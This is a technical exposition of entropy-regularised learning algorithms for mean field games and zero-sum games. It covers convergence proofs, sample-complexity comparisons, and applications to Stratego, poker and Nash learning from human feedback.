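Write $J^\tau(\mu,\pi)$ for the expected total reward of an agent that uses $\pi$ in a population with mean field $\mu$, minus $\tau$ times its expected penalty for departing from a reference policy $\rho$. Suppose transitions do not depend on the population. The states an agent visits, and the penalties it pays, then depend only on its own policy. Adding up the Lasry–Lions condition over all steps of the game gives, for any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that generate the mean fields $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

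$$J^\tau(\mu,\pi)-J^\tau(\mu,\pi')\;\le\;J^\tau(\mu',\pi)-J^\tau(\mu',\pi').$$

The advantage of $\pi$ over $\pi'$ is therefore no larger when everyone uses $\pi$ than when everyone uses $\pi'$.

If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ were two different regularised equilibria, each would be the only best reply to its own mean field. The left side would be positive and the right side negative, contradicting the inequality. A monotone game therefore has exactly one regularised equilibrium at every positive temperature, and the path of equilibria has no turning points as $\tau$ falls.

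The contraction theorem required a temperature high enough to make agents react weakly to the population. Monotonicity restricts the direction of their reaction but not its strength, so an algorithm still has to take small steps to avoid overshooting. Monotonicity also distinguishes these games from the PPAD-complete games of Yardim and colleagues, which likewise have transitions that do not depend on the population.

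### Regularised mirror descent

Regularised mirror descent uses the same forward and backward passes as online mirror descent, except that the action values $Q_h(s,a)$ at step $h$ also count later penalties. If $\pi$ is the current policy, the new one is

$$\pi^{\text{new}}_h(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_h(a\mid s)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\rho_h(a\mid s)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\bigl(\eta\,Q_h(s,a)\bigr).$$

This is the geometric-mean rule from the previous section, applied at every time and state. When $\eta=1/\tau$, the current policy drops out of the rule, and in a game with a single decision the rule becomes the softmax loop.

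In the left–right game with double the crowding penalty on the right, the softmax loop cycles at $\tau=0.1$. With $\eta=1$ and 80 per cent on the left at the start, the share on the left instead goes from 0.800 to 0.700, 0.660, 0.650 and 0.647, which is the regularised equilibrium to three decimals. The exploitability of this equilibrium is 0.021, while the softmax loop got no lower than about 0.10 in this game.

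To state the general result, let $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ be the regularised equilibrium and let

$$D=\sum_h\sum_s\mu^*_h(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)$$

measure how far the current policy is from it, with each state weighted by how many agents visit it in equilibrium. Isobe and colleagues prove that for every $\tau>0$ there is a step limit $\eta^*>0$ such that, for $\eta\le\eta^*$,

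$$D_{t+1}\le\Bigl(1-\frac{\tau\eta}{2}\Bigr)D_t.$$

The theorem assumes that:

- transitions do not depend on the population;
- rewards satisfy the weak Lasry–Lions condition, so the original game may have many equilibria;
- rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field;
- states, actions and steps are finite in number, and the reference policy gives every action some probability.

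The first assumption excludes epidemic models, in which the chance of infection depends on the share of people infected, and traffic models in which congestion slows cars. It allows games in which crowding affects players only by lowering their rewards.

Earlier results for this kind of rule had slower rates. According to Isobe and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under strict monotonicity, the average policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the regularised equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. In *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game*, Dong, Wang and Yu (2025) proved the first rate for the current policy, which is $1/T$ after $T$ rounds when costs and transitions are known exactly. Their games are more general because agents can also differ in how strongly they interact.

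### The proof in continuous and in discrete learning time

The differential equation behind the rule is easier to analyse. It is the equation used for zero-sum games, with the rate $Q_h-\tau\log(\pi_h/\rho_h)$ at each time and state. Differentiating $D$ gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\sum_h\sum_s\mu^*_h(s)\sum_a(\pi_h-\pi^*_h)\Bigl(Q_h-\tau\log\frac{\pi_h}{\rho_h}\Bigr).$$

The next step turns this sum of local differences into a difference of total rewards. If one agent switches from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$ while the population stays as it is, its total gain is the sum of its gains at each decision along its new route. Because transitions do not depend on the population, that route visits states in the proportions $\mu^*$, which are exactly the weights in $D$. With transitions that depend on the population, the agent would visit other states and the two sums would not match. The result is

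$$\frac{dD}{dt}=J^\tau(\mu,\pi)-J^\tau(\mu,\pi^*)-\tau D.$$

Monotonicity bounds the difference of the first two terms from above by $J^\tau(\mu^*,\pi)-J^\tau(\mu^*,\pi^*)$, which is at most zero because $\pi^*$ is the best reply to $\mu^*$. Hence $dD/dt\le-\tau D$, the same rate as in zero-sum games.

A finite step adds an error, the relative entropy of the old policy with respect to the new one:

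$$D_{t+1}\le(1-\tau\eta)\,D_t+\sum_h\sum_s\mu^*_h(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^t_h(\cdot\mid s),\pi^{t+1}_h(\cdot\mid s)\bigr).$$

Isobe and colleagues show that the error is at most $C\eta^2D_t$ for some constant $C$, so at least half of the decrease remains if the step is at most $\tau/(2C)$.

This bound is hard to prove for two reasons. First, the values contain logarithms of probabilities, which diverge as a probability approaches zero, so the proof first shows that the algorithm keeps every probability above a positive floor. Second, the values at each step depend on earlier policies through the mean field and on later policies through future rewards, so, unlike in a finite-horizon Markov game, no step's policy can settle before the rest.

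The floor and the step limit both fall exponentially in $H/\tau$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For ten steps, two actions, a uniform reference policy and $\tau=0.1$, the formula in the preprint gives an $\eta^*$ below $10^{-47}$. The theorem establishes convergence at every temperature, but the number of rounds it guarantees is too large to be useful for a game like this one.

Games with a single decision don't need such a small step. The step limit that Sokota and colleagues proved for zero-sum games also applies to them, because the proof uses the zero-sum property only to remove a sum that monotonicity makes zero or negative. Magnetic mirror descent, which is the same rule with a rescaled $\eta$, therefore converges for $\eta\le\tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the most that any reward can change per unit of change in the population's choices. Isobe and colleagues used $\eta=0.1$ in their experiment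 with a longer game. The exponential dependence probably comes from the proof.

### Removing the bias by moving the reference

The limit of regularised mirror descent is still biased. The bias is at most $\tau$ times the penalty on a best response, so it depends on the reference policy $\rho$ as well as on $\tau$. If $\rho$ is a Nash equilibrium, it is a best response to itself and incurs no penalty, so there is no bias at any temperature.

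This suggests solving the regularised game, making its solution the new reference policy, and repeating. If $\sigma^k$ is the reference policy in round $k$, the next one is the policy $\sigma^{k+1}$ that satisfies

$$\sigma^{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Bigl\{J(\mu^{k+1},\pi)-\tau\,\mathcal D(\pi,\sigma^k)\Bigr\},$$

where $\mu^{k+1}$ is the mean field of $\sigma^{k+1}$ itself, $J$ is the ordinary total reward, and $\mathcal D(\pi,\sigma^k)$ is the expected sum of relative entropies of $\pi$ with respect to $\sigma^k$ along the route of an agent that uses $\pi$.

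The table applies this to the left–right game with unequal penalties, whose Nash equilibrium is $p=2/3$. The temperature stays at $\tau=1$ throughout.

| Round | Share on the left | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.655 | 0.012 |

The first round gives the ordinary regularised equilibrium. Each further round reduces the error by about 40 per cent, and after ten rounds the exploitability is about 0.001. With a fixed uniform reference policy, reaching the same exploitability would require a temperature of about 0.004.

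In a game with one decision, $\sigma^{k+1}(a)$ is proportional to $\sigma^k(a)\exp(q^{k+1}(a)/\tau)$, where $q^{k+1}(a)$ is the reward of action $a$ in the new population. After $K$ rounds, the policy is the softmax of the average of these rewards at temperature $\tau/K$, with the first reference policy as the prior. The influence of the first reference policy therefore shrinks as $K$ grows, even though $\tau$ is fixed.

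### The proximal-point method

This scheme is the proximal-point method from optimisation. To maximise a function, it repeatedly maximises the function minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. It uses values at the new policy, as does the idealised rule of Cen and colleagues for zero-sum games. Mirror descent uses values at the old policy, which can make it overshoot. In a mean field game, the function also changes from round to round because the population does.

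Isobe and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for this method under weak monotonicity. The distance from $\sigma^k$ to the set of Nash equilibria goes to zero for a fixed $\tau$, without averaging. Besides the assumptions above, the preprint requires that every state can be reached at each step from some state and action. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

Covering weakly monotone games matters because Perolat, Perrin and colleagues had proved convergence of the current policy in continuous learning time only for strictly monotone games. Strict monotonicity excludes even games whose rewards do not depend on the population, because they satisfy the monotonicity condition with equality.

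The proof compares $\sigma^k$ with an arbitrary Nash equilibrium $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$. Let $D_k$ now be the relative entropy of $\pi^*$ with respect to $\sigma^k$, weighted by $\mu^*$. Monotonicity gives

$$\tau(D_{k+1}-D_k)\;\le\;J(\mu^*,\sigma^{k+1})-J(\mu^*,\pi^*)-\tau\,\mathcal D(\sigma^{k+1},\sigma^k).$$

The reward difference on the right is at most zero because $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\mu^*$, and the last term is at most zero because relative entropies are never negative. So no round moves the policy away from any equilibrium. Since $D_k$ cannot fall below zero, both terms must tend to zero as $k$ grows.

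Isobe and colleagues use the reward difference because the weights in the last term change with the mean field. To show that a policy that loses almost nothing against $\mu^*$ is close to an equilibrium, they use Łojasiewicz's inequality. By this inequality, the absolute value of a polynomial on a bounded set is at least a positive constant times some power of the distance to its nearest zero. The reward loss against $\mu^*$ is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, so the inequality applies. The power can be large and the constant is unknown, so the argument gives no rate.

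The preprint's version of this step has a gap. The reward loss is zero exactly at the best responses to $\mu^*$, which need not all be equilibria. In the symmetric left–right game, every policy is a best response to an even split, so the reward difference is always zero and gives no information about $p$. The last term closes the gap in this game. It forces successive policies together, and the bound on $D_k$ keeps $p$ away from 0 and 1, so the policy can stop moving only at $p=1/2$. Games in which the limit gives some actions zero probability need a more careful argument.

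### How accurately to solve each round

The proximal-point method requires solving a regularised game exactly in every round. Isobe and colleagues approximate the solution with a fixed number of mirror descent steps before each change of reference policy. Their method, approximate proximal point (APP), differs from regularised mirror descent only in that it occasionally updates $\rho$.

Isobe and colleagues tested APP on a standard benchmark in which agents move around a ring of positions, want to be near a bar and dislike crowds. With a fixed reference policy, the algorithm settled at a biased solution. When the reference policy was updated, exploitability kept falling. The theorems don't cover this experiment, because the crowding term in the reward, $-\log\mu(s)$, is not Lipschitz continuous near zero, and because there is no proof for the combination of the two loops. They conjecture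 that a rate can be derived.

Whether APP converges can depend on the number of inner steps between updates of the reference policy. With a single step, the reference policy always equals the current policy, so the pull towards it vanishes and APP becomes ordinary online mirror descent. That algorithm spirals outward in rock–paper–scissors, where an agent earns the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it. Near the equilibrium, we can calculate that with $\eta=\tau=0.1$ the policies still spiral outward if the reference policy changes every 17 steps, but converge if it changes every 18 steps or less often. With 100 steps between updates, each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.38.

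### Prior descent

Cui and Koeppl tried the same outer loop in 2021 and called it prior descent, where "prior" means the reference policy. They ran 100 rounds of the softmax loop at a fixed temperature, made the resulting policy the new reference policy, and repeated. In rock–paper–scissors and the left–right game, the method found the exact mean field equilibrium without lowering the temperature.

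In the epidemic game, prior descent reached an exploitability of about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best fixed temperature with a uniform reference policy. Cui and Koeppl gave no convergence proof, and the later theorem does not apply because infections in this game depend on the population. At a constant temperature, some runs had not converged after 1,000 outer rounds.

They multiplied the temperature by a constant $c\ge1$ after each outer round to stabilise the method. They reasoned that a better reference policy is harder to improve on, so the algorithm should stay closer to it. At a high enough temperature, the inner loop converges and its solution is at most slightly worse than the reference policy.

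However, if the temperature grows geometrically, the policy may stop before it reaches an equilibrium. In a game with one decision, the log-odds can move in round $k$ by at most an amount proportional to $1/\tau_k$, and these amounts have a finite sum when $\tau_k$ grows geometrically. In the left–right game with unequal penalties, starting at $\tau=1$ and doubling the temperature every round leaves the share on the left at 0.617, with an exploitability of 0.057. Five rounds at constant temperature already give a lower exploitability. A temperature that rises more slowly, for example in proportion to $k$, avoids this limit because the sum of $1/k$ is infinite.

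### The same idea in zero-sum games

Perolat, Munos and colleagues used a moving reference policy in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their method, now known as regularised Nash dynamics, has three parts:

1. Subtract $\tau\log(\pi_i/\rho_i)$ from each player's reward and add the opponent's corresponding term, so that the game stays zero-sum.
2. Follow the learning dynamics until they settle at the regularised equilibrium.
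3. Make that equilibrium the new reference policy and start again.

The calculation for the proximal-point method is simpler in a matrix game because no mean field enters the weights. Each change of reference policy lowers the relative entropy of any Nash equilibrium with respect to the current policies by at least $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma^{k+1},\sigma^k)$, summed over both players.

In matching pennies, each change of reference policy near the equilibrium multiplies the distance to it by $\tau/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$, which is 0.71 at $\tau=1$ and 0.10 at $\tau=0.1$. A thousandfold reduction therefore takes 20 changes at $\tau=1$ and three at $\tau=0.1$. But for each regularised game, magnetic mirror descent takes about ten steps at $\tau=1$ and about 700 at $\tau=0.1$ to reduce the divergence to a thousandth of its initial value. The total is about 200 steps at $\tau=1$ and 2,100 at $\tau=0.1$. With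 a moving reference policy, a moderate temperature can therefore be faster than a low one and still have no bias in the limit. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, approximates this procedure with neural networks.

Abe and colleagues' adaptively perturbed mirror descent also pulls the policy towards an anchor, which it replaces at fixed intervals. Isobe and colleagues cite it among the methods with last-iterate convergence in games with finitely many players. Another option is to weaken the pull gradually. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Regularized Gradient Methods for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) proves guarantees for two algorithms that do this, updating once per round from noisy feedback. The guarantees hold at every round, and the user need not fix the length of the run in advance.

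### Replacing the inner loop with one trial step

A proximal step is hard to compute because it needs the rewards of a population that does not exist yet. An extragradient method estimates them with a trial step. Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues (2026), in *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria*, apply this to static mean field games, in which each agent chooses a single point and its cost depends on where the others are. If $\mu_k$ is the population's distribution and $c(\mu,x)$ is the cost of point $x$, one round is

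$$\nu_k(x)\propto\mu_k(x)\,e^{-\eta c(\mu_k,x)},\qquad \mu_{k+1}(x)\propto\mu_k(x)\,e^{-\eta c(\nu_k,x)}.$$

Like multiplicative weights, this rule does not change the equilibria. In the evenly matched rock–paper–scissors game, it converges to the equilibrium when started near it, for any $\eta$ below $\sqrt3$. At $\eta=1.22$, each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.87.

The points may form a continuous region, which a computer has to replace with a grid. Under weak monotonicity, Bayraktar and colleagues bound the exploitability of the average distribution in terms of the grid spacing and the number of rounds, so a user can choose both to reach a target accuracy. Rates for the current distribution require strong monotonicity, which means that crowding lowers rewards by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between two distributions. The method does not need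 a potential or costs that are convex in the agent's own position, but it does not cover games with several steps.

### Which equilibrium the algorithm reaches

A weakly monotone game can have many equilibria. Suppose the left side of the symmetric left–right game has two lanes, and only the total number of agents on the left matters. In every equilibrium, half of the agents go left, but they can split between the two lanes in any way.

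Bayraktar and colleagues show that, as the temperature goes to zero, a fixed reference policy $\rho$ selects the equilibrium with the smallest relative entropy with respect to $\rho$, provided that this minimum is finite and only one equilibrium attains it. In the example, a uniform reference policy leads to a quarter of the agents in each left lane. A reference policy that favours the first left lane over the second by three to one leads to $3/8$ of the agents in the first and $1/8$ in the second.

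For finite games with one decision, the proof resembles the one for zero-sum games. Let $\sigma_\tau$ be the regularised equilibrium and $\pi^*$ any Nash equilibrium. By monotonicity, $\pi^*$ earns at least as much as $\sigma_\tau$ in the population generated by $\sigma_\tau$, so $\sigma_\tau$ can be the best reply in the regularised game only if its penalty is no larger:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\sigma_\tau,\rho)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\rho).$$

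This holds at every temperature and for every Nash equilibrium, so it also holds in the limit. In finite games, both conditions hold if $\rho$ gives every action positive probability, because the equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set and relative entropy is strictly convex. On a continuous region they can fail. For example, if every equilibrium puts the whole population on a single point and $\rho$ is uniform, then every equilibrium has infinite entropy relative to $\rho$.

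Moving the reference policy can select a different equilibrium than keeping it fixed and lowering the temperature. Suppose agents choose between A, B and C. Choosing A earns a reward equal to the share of agents on C, choosing B earns nothing, and choosing C loses an amount equal to the share on A. The equilibria are all the populations in which nobody chooses C. With a fixed uniform reference policy and a temperature going to zero, agents end up split equally between A and B. With a moving reference policy that starts out uniform and $\tau=1$, about 63 per cent end up on A. While some agents still choose C, A earns slightly more than B, so it gains a lead, which each new reference policy preserves.

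The two methods reach the same equilibrium when all equilibrium policies earn the same in every population that the algorithm passes through, as in the two-lane example. By the proximal-point calculation, the relative entropy of every equilibrium with respect to the current policy then falls by the same amount in each round, so the equilibrium closest to the starting policy remains the closest until the policy reaches it. In other games, the equilibrium that a moving reference policy reaches can depend on both the temperature and the starting policy.

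## Learning from samples and with neural networks

The algorithms so far use the game's exact rewards and transition probabilities. In practice these are often unknown, and an algorithm has to estimate the action values from the observed outcomes of agents' actions. These estimates contain random errors, and the temperature determines how strongly the errors change the policy.

Suppose the population in the left–right game is evenly split, so both sides have the same value, but the estimates overrate left by 0.1. The softmax policy then goes left with probability 0.525 at $\tau=1$, 0.731 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.99995 at $\tau=0.01$. A single agent would lose nothing, because both sides are equally good. But if all agents share the same estimates, they crowd onto the left, and the exploitability is 0.03 at $\tau=1$, 0.34 at $\tau=0.1$ and 1.00 at $\tau=0.01$.

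### Learning the values and the population in turn

*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* gives a version of its softmax loop that works from samples. It needs a simulator that returns a reward and a random next state for any state $s$, action $a$ and population distribution $m$. Each round has three parts:

1. **Soft Q-learning.** The algorithm keeps $m$ fixed and queries the simulator once for every state–action pair. It moves each value $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r(s,a,m)+\tau\log\sum_b\exp(Q(s',b)/\tau)-f(Q)$, where $s'$ is the sampled next state. It repeats this $n$ times.
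2. **Empirical transition kernel.** The algorithm draws $N$ fresh next states for every pair and uses their frequencies as an estimate $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ of the transition probabilities.
3. **Population update.** With $\hat\pi$ the softmax policy for the learned values, the new distribution is $\sum_{s,a}m(s)\,\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$.

The offset $f(Q)$ can be the current value of one fixed pair. Without it, all values would drift by roughly the average reward at each full step. The offset does not affect the policy, because it shifts all values equally.

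Let $Q^*$ be the exact soft values for the fixed population, $d$ the number of state–action pairs, and $c$ the probability in the minorization condition that the next state comes from the common distribution. With step sizes $4/(c(n+n_0))$ and a large enough constant $n_0$, the expected squared span of the error after $n$ iterations is at most

$$\sqrt e\;\mathrm{sp}(Q_0-Q^*)^2\Bigl(\frac{n_0}{n+n_0}\Bigr)^2+\frac{8192\,e^2\log d}{c^3}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sp}(Q^*)^2}{n+n_0}.$$

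The first term is the remaining initial error, which falls like $1/n^2$. The second comes from sampling noise and falls like $1/n$. The proof splits each error into a part common to all pairs and a remainder. The common part does not affect the policy. Applying the average update in full multiplies the size of the remainder by at most $1-c$, and standard results on noisy iterations then give the rate.

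As in the contraction theorem, the temperature does not appear in these factors and enters only when the softmax turns values into a policy:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\|_1^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{sp}(Q_n-Q^*)^2.$$

By this bound, a temperature ten times lower requires about a hundred times as many samples for the same accuracy of the policy.

The constants are large. In the paper's network example, where users choose between two routes, $c=0.68$ and $d=4$, so the theorem requires $n_0\ge30{,}681$. Guaranteeing a typical error of a tenth of $\mathrm{sp}(Q^*)$ would take about 27 million iterations. The experiments confirm the rate, with the squared error falling like $n^{-0.88}$ for $n_0=30{,}681$ and $n^{-0.93}$ for $n_0=100$.

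### Where the error floor comes from

With a fixed number of samples per round, the population distribution first approaches the equilibrium geometrically and then stops improving. The paper reports the remaining $\ell_1$ error in the network example at $\tau=2$, averaged over 100 runs. The last column shows what the model's equations predict if the estimated transition kernel is the only source of error.

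| Inner samples, $n=N$ | Measured error floor | Prediction from kernel noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.04 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | about 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | about 0.0037 | 0.0039 |

An $\ell_1$ error of 0.04 means that the share of users with a bad connection, 23.8 per cent in equilibrium, is off by two percentage points. The close match shows that errors in the learned values contribute almost nothing here. At $\tau=2$ these errors barely change the policy, and a small change in the policy hardly affects the population because the two routes have similar success rates. The experiment therefore tests the estimation of the kernel, but provides little evidence about how sampling noise behaves at low temperatures.

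The error floor disappears if the number of samples grows from round to round. In a second experiment, the error shrank by a factor of about 0.8 per round while the number of samples grew by a factor of $1/0.8^2\approx1.56$. Most of the samples are then drawn in the last few rounds, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a total number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. This holds for a fixed temperature above the contraction threshold, with the error measured relative to the regularised equilibrium.

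### What the algorithm may observe and control

A simulator that accepts any population is a strong requirement, since a city, for example, can't force its drivers into a chosen configuration to see what happens next.

uz Zaman, Koppel and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path*, follow one agent without ever restarting it. Their algorithm counts the agent's transitions to estimate the kernel, learns action values from the same path, and applies the softmax to ordinary values. It updates the policy quickly and the population estimate slowly. Doing the reverse would solve a different problem, mean field control, in which the agents cooperate to maximise their common reward. Because the policy keeps changing, so do the probabilities the algorithm is trying to estimate. Learning rates that decay within each episode keep this drift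 small. The method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples.

Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, instead let $N$ agents play the actual game. The algorithm can set their policies but not their states. It keeps the policies fixed while it estimates action values, and waits several steps between updates so the population can settle. Each agent then updates its policy once, maximising the estimated value plus the regulariser minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is the squared Euclidean distance, because Lipschitz bounds are harder to prove for relative entropy.

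The number of policy updates is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and each needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ value updates. The resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the regularised equilibrium, plus an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ from the finite population. In this version, all agents use values learned from the first agent's experience. If each agent learns only from its own observations, their policies become different, which disturbs everyone's value estimates. The number of value updates is then $\varepsilon^{-2-a}$, where $a\ge0$ depends on the game and has no general upper bound.

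The two groups disagree about how to compare their results. Yardim and colleagues object that the single-path method still lets the algorithm manipulate the population. uz Zaman and colleagues reply that $N$ agents produce $N$ sample paths. Reducing the $1/\sqrt N$ error to $\varepsilon$ requires about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ agents, so the total is again about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples. The number of time steps matters more for a real population that learns in parallel, while the total number of samples matters more for a simulation on one computer.

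The method with $N$ agents requires the population to settle down under every policy. This fails if, for example, a policy makes agents alternate between two places forever. The single-path method requires only that the agent can reach every state from every other under some policy. Both methods assume a contraction, so they need enough regularisation.

In *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games*, Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) assume an intermediate kind of access. The algorithm can restart an agent from a fixed distribution over states and simulate its steps for a chosen population, but it cannot choose the starting state. It uses a trust-region method, which limits how far each update moves the policy, and needs at most about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ interactions to reach an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in the regularised game.

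This theorem replaces the contraction assumption with a weaker one. Let $F(m)$ be the population's distribution after $M$ steps if agents respond optimally to $m$ in the regularised game. For some fixed $M$ and some $C<1$, all pairs of distributions must satisfy

$$\sum_s\bigl(m(s)-m'(s)\bigr)\bigl(F(m)(s)-F(m')(s)\bigr)\;\le\;C\sum_s\bigl(m(s)-m'(s)\bigr)^2.$$

In a version of the left–right game where agents choose a side at every step, having more agents on the left makes fewer of them choose left next. The sum on the left-hand side of the condition is then zero or negative, so the condition holds at every temperature, including those at which the softmax loop cycles. A population that moves only part of the way towards $F(m)$ can avoid the overshoot. The full theorem also requires each policy to have a single long-run distribution, which a small chance of random reassignment would ensure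 in this game.

The algorithms above nest one loop inside another. *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a single loop that updates the policy and the population together, taking one entropy-regularised policy step per iteration instead of solving the agent's decision problem for each population. The method also handles continuous states, by representing the population through averages of smooth functions. Each iteration takes little computation, but the error falls like $T^{-1/5}$ after $T$ iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many iterations.

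The table leaves out logarithms and constants. The last column shows how many times more work the bound requires when $\varepsilon$ is halved.

| Method | Access to the game | Bound | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loops with average rewards | Any state, action and population | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, with growing sample sizes | 4 |
| uz Zaman and colleagues | One agent's path, without restarts | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples | 16 |
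| Yardim and colleagues, shared policy | $N$ agents' policies, but not their states | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ time steps, plus an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ | 4 |
| Yardim and colleagues, independent | Each agent's own observations | $\varepsilon^{-2-a}$ time steps, with a similar population error | $4\times2^a$ |
| Xie and colleagues | Evaluation of a policy for a chosen population | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ iterations | 32 |
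| Ocello and colleagues | Restarts from a fixed distribution, for a chosen population | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ interactions | 64 |

The exponents are not directly comparable because Ocello and colleagues measure the error $\varepsilon$ by exploitability, while Yardim and colleagues measure it by the distance between policies. Near a regularised equilibrium, exploitability is proportional to the square of that distance, so an exploitability of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of order 0.1.

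Yardim and colleagues' 2024 comparison lists a much worse earlier bound of $\varepsilon^{-4|A|}$ samples for a method by Anahtarci and colleagues. With five actions, halving the error $\varepsilon$ would take about a million times as many samples.

All these bounds treat the temperature as fixed. Ocello and colleagues argue that regularisation does little harm if its bias is no larger than the $1/\sqrt N$ error of the mean field approximation. With 10,000 agents, that suggests a temperature of order 0.01. At that temperature, the factor $1/\tau^2$ in the two-loop bound is about 10,000, and the contraction condition fails in many games.

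### A taxi game with too many states for a table

For large games, a neural network can replace the table of values. Cui and Koeppl tried this in 2021 on a taxi game with about $2^{27}$ states, five actions and 100 steps. Taxis carry passengers within two regions of nine tiles each, and the second region pays 20 per cent more. A taxi gets stuck with probability ten times the share of taxis on its tile, up to 70 per cent. As in the left–right game, the taxis should divide between the two regions.

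The algorithm trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts action values, to respond to the current mean field. It then applied a softmax to the predicted values and simulated 200 taxis to get the next mean field. One extra taxi on a tile raises the chance of a jam there by five percentage points in a single simulation, so the algorithm averaged five simulations. Each experiment had only 15 rounds because every round involved training a network. Cui and Koeppl repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

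No temperature gave both convergence and a good policy. At low temperatures the taxis oscillated between the regions. A high temperature pulls the policy towards the uniform reference policy, which had an exploitability of about 35 because most states require a specific action. The contraction theorem covers this game if the algorithm can compute exact values and the temperature is high enough, but a policy so close to uniform is of little use. A better reference policy might help, but Cui and Koeppl did not test a moving reference policy because training takes so much computation.

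Results were better in the epidemic game, where exploitability could be computed exactly. With a network, a positive temperature appeared to improve convergence and reduce exploitability, but convergence required a higher temperature than with exact values. This would be expected if the softmax magnifies errors in the values by $1/\tau$, but the runs with a network were also much shorter, which could also explain the difference.

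### Stratego and poker

The largest successes have been in two-player zero-sum games. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained a program, DeepNash, on about 5.5 billion games against itself. Its version of regularised Nash dynamics uses one network for the current policy and earlier versions of that network as reference policies. DeepNash does not search ahead during play.

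DeepNash won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of several existing programs. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games against human experts on the Gravon platform, which placed it among the top three players there. These win rates measure strength only against particular opponents, and Stratego is far too large for exploitability to be computed. The convergence theorem covers the exact dynamics in continuous learning time, but not neural networks trained on sampled games.

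Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, built a stronger program for a few thousand dollars. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players in history. The program also searches during play, so this result does not show how much of the improvement comes from regularisation. The proof for magnetic mirror descent does not cover the search or the neural network.

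Strong play does not require an entropy term. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) combined a form of counterfactual regret minimisation with search. Their program, Pluribus, beat professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player poker, although counterfactual regret minimisation is not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium with six players.

A comparison on smaller games gives better evidence about the learning rules themselves. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2025) reports more than 5,000 training runs on games such as versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see the opponent's moves. These games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly, but large enough to train networks on.

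In one comparison, methods designed for hidden information did not outperform general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a network to make rewarding actions more likely. The specialised methods build on fictitious play, counterfactual regret minimisation or repeated best responses. A policy gradient method with an entropy bonus resembles magnetic mirror descent if it also limits the size of each update. The theory of magnetic mirror descent therefore offers a plausible explanation for the result, but it does not prove that these networks converge.

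### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers also use regularised games to train language models. The usual method trains a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Single scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train a preference model, which estimates the probability $P(y\succ y')$ that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ for a given prompt. Two policies then play a game in which each produces a response, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the game is zero-sum after subtracting $1/2$ from each payoff. People prefer a Nash equilibrium policy's responses at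 least half the time on average, whatever policy it plays against.

Each player also pays $\tau$ times the relative entropy of its policy with respect to a reference policy $\rho$, usually the model before this training. The regularised equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\rho(y)\,\exp\!\Bigl(\frac1\tau\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,P(y\succ y')\Bigr).$$

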